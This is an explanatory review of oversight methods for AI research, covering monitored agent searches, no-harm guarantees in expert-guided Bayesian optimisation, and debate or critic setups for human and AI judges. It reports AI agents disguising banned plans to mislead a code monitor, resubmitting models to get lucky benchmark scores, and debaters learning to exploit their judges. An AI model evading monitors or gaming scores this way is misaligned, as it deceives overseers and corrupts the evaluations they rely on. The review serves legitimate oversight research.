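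Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built vetoes into a search in which AI agents devised ways to make small language models safer. An agent could not run a method until a language-model monitor had approved the code. After training, a separate program disqualified the method, whatever its safety score, if the model had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Without such a rule, the search could settle on a method that made the model harmless only by making it useless. Some methods proposed by human researchers for comparison also failed this check.

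A veto can only stop problems its holder can see, so these checks would have missed a loss of skill in translation, for example. Agents also tried to mislead the monitor in eight of the 1,601 methods, such as by disguising a banned plan. None of the eight reached the top three for its task, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

The timing of feedback also matters. A developer can block a chatbot's answer before a user reads it, but rejecting an agent's result does not restore a file the agent has already deleted.

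### Limiting the harm from bad advice

Measurements can also control how far a search relies on its judge, as in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024). The algorithm proposes a setting, an expert judges whether it is worth testing, and the algorithm learns to predict the expert's answers. Separately, it uses direct measurements to estimate a range of plausible values for every setting, including untested ones.

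In each round, the algorithm finds the setting whose range has the highest top, which it would test without advice. It also finds a candidate that takes the expert's opinion into account. It considers this advised candidate only if it could still be the best, meaning that the top of its range is at least as high as the bottom of every other setting's range. The advised candidate must also be uncertain enough for a test to be informative, which by default means that its range is at least a third as wide as the unadvised candidate's.

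Suppose the aim is a battery electrolyte with high conductivity, and measurements put one recipe's conductivity between 8 and 9 in some unit. If the expert favours a recipe with an estimated range of 5 to 7, the algorithm rejects it, because even the top of that range is below 8. If the range is 5 to 10, the algorithm may test the recipe. If the test then narrows the range to between 5.5 and 6.5, the algorithm will not test that recipe again, however strongly she recommends it.

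These rules limit the cost of each mistake. Let h be half the width of the advised candidate's range, and let η be 3, the default. The best setting cannot lie above the top of the unadvised candidate's range, which is at most 2ηh above its bottom. The top of the advised candidate's range is at least as high as that bottom, and the candidate's true value is at most 2h below its own top. As long as the ranges are correct,

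shortfall from the best setting ≤ 2ηh + 2h = 2(1 + η)h.

Each test narrows the ranges, so repeated mistakes do less and less harm. Xu and colleagues prove that, even if the expert deliberately gives bad advice, with high probability the total shortfall grows no faster with the number of tests than the standard guarantee allows without an expert. They call this a no-harm guarantee, but it concerns the rate of progress. The bound still contains a constant that increases with η, so bad advice can delay a search. They also prove that the algorithm queries the expert less and less often.

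In one test, four battery experts each labelled 50 random recipes, and a model fitted to each expert's labels then gave advice in that expert's place. The advice sped up the search on two tasks with familiar electrolytes. On two tasks with new kinds of material, the experts' own choices of what to test did worse than random ones, but the algorithm did about as well with the advice as it would have without it. The experts were least reliable on unfamiliar material, which is also where people overseeing advanced AI would most need advice.

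An earlier method by Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024) also has a no-harm guarantee, but it relies on a schedule that gradually reduces the influence of the expert's comparisons. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) uses the same idea, adding an uncertainty to the expert's preferences that grows with the square of the number of rounds. A guarantee that relies on such a schedule holds only in the long run. On the new battery materials, the 2024 method struggled to make progress within the test's 40 measurements.

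A search with a no-harm guarantee can still be unsafe. Xu and colleagues' algorithm treats the expert's "reject" only as advice and can test its own candidate without asking her. A laboratory with dangerous equipment would still need a separate veto.

### Why the guarantee needs measurements

The algorithm can overrule the expert only because measurements give it another source of information about quality. Suppose a judge makes the same choices between answers in two cases, but her choice is always the better answer in the first case and always the worse one in the second. An algorithm that receives only her choices must behave identically in both cases, whatever rule it uses to discount her advice. If it finds the best answer in one case, it therefore finds the worst in the other.

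A developer could therefore use such a guarantee for programs with thorough tests or for proofs that a computer can check, but not for research plans where human judgment is the only check. The search does not need many measurements. In the simulations by Haltia and colleagues, when each measurement used 20 times as much of the budget as a comparison, the algorithm still spent 59% of its budget on measurements, or roughly four measurements and 60 comparisons per search. A developer would have reason to measure more if the expert had a consistent bias.

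### Research with a score

The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues did well because they had scores to guide them. They worked on ten known failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy and complying with disguised harmful requests. Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the same failure in parallel. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its score. The agents could read one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

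The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on one benchmark alone. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how far the method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, as a percentage, and then took the geometric mean of these percentages. A method that closes 50% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 50%, while one that closes 90%, 60% and 0% scores zero, even though its ordinary average is also 50%.

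For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% in a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

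For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of these problems each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. On all seven failures the researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In a fairer comparison, some agents started from a human idea and others chose their own, and the two groups did about equally well.

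The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. The highest of ten scores for the same model will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true average. The physicists on C-2U, by contrast, repeated a shot to find out whether its success was real. Averaging all of a model's scores would remove the incentive to resubmit it for a better one.

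Some of the scores also depended on judgment, since language models graded several of the benchmarks and the audits. The agents could have learned to please those graders to some extent, although the variety of tests makes this less likely to explain all the gains. Somebody also had to choose the ten failures. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can hand over tasks with an easily verified number but still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

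### Research without a score

Models do much worse at predicting which research proposals experts prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Because the set is small, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and Fable 5 was only just above chance. None of the other models, including the newer Claude Opus 5, did clearly better than chance.

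The human figure is also approximate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. When they used only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

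These results do not contradict those of Jaffe and Sherburn, who scored models by the results of their experiments, not by agreement with experts. A low score on the proposals could mean that models have poor judgment, or that experts share tastes that models don't. Carrying out both proposals in even ten pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

This uncertainty matters if AI systems are to do safety research themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that such research could fail even if no system tries to sabotage it. The results could look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. The success of Chen and colleagues' agents doesn't rebut this argument, because the benchmarks in that work exposed methods that failed.

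### Debates with human judges

Giving a judge help from AI can also improve her feedback. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate and consultancy with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The project's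 five experiments involved 507 people in total.

The improvement is less impressive than it appears. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, and the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give. If the debates had only confused the judges into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points, more than half the observed gain. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups of that size, a gap this large between the final scores would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if both methods worked equally well. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

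*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. The two experiments together are better evidence than either alone, but people in both were still wrong fairly often after the debate.

### Critics for AI judges

AI judges benefit less consistently. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly short of statistical significance. Discussion among several judges could also mislead them. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

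Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied why help works for some AI judges and not others. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers knew which answers were correct from program tests and the logic puzzles' solutions.

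They measured success by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in one of the three was only 7 points. Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

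The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, judges did much less checking of their own after hearing from it and took its word instead. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before relying on a critic. They also found that one critique was about as useful as a longer exchange, which would make the method cheaper to run. Their explanation of when critics help is still tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

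### Does such help extend oversight?

A judge can often check a specific objection that she could not have found herself. For example, she may be unable to review a thousand-line program, but if a critic names an input that crashes it, she only has to run it with that input. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques also included some invented problems.

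This works best when the objection is easy to verify. An objection to a research plan may be as hard to assess as the plan itself, and Elasky and colleagues describe success on such tasks as a hypothesis that still needs testing. In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Judges who had the same information as the debaters did not consistently do better with debate than alone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from supplying missing facts, as the full passages did for the reward model, rather than from helping the judge weigh arguments better.

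AI assistance can also make a good judge worse. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a no-harm rule, which requires that an AI system revising a person's shortlist of answers only rarely remove the right one. The rule is sensible, but checking whether a system meets it requires cases with known answers, just as the guarantee for laboratory searches requires measurements.

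The debaters in these experiments argued as instructed, but had not been trained to persuade these particular judges. Such training could reward arguments that exploit a judge's biases, much as RLHF can reward answers that do. Carro and colleagues describe two relevant experiments from 2026. In one, training through debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The higher accuracy suggests that the benefit outweighed the exploitation in that case, but researchers could not establish this for problems whose answers they cannot check.
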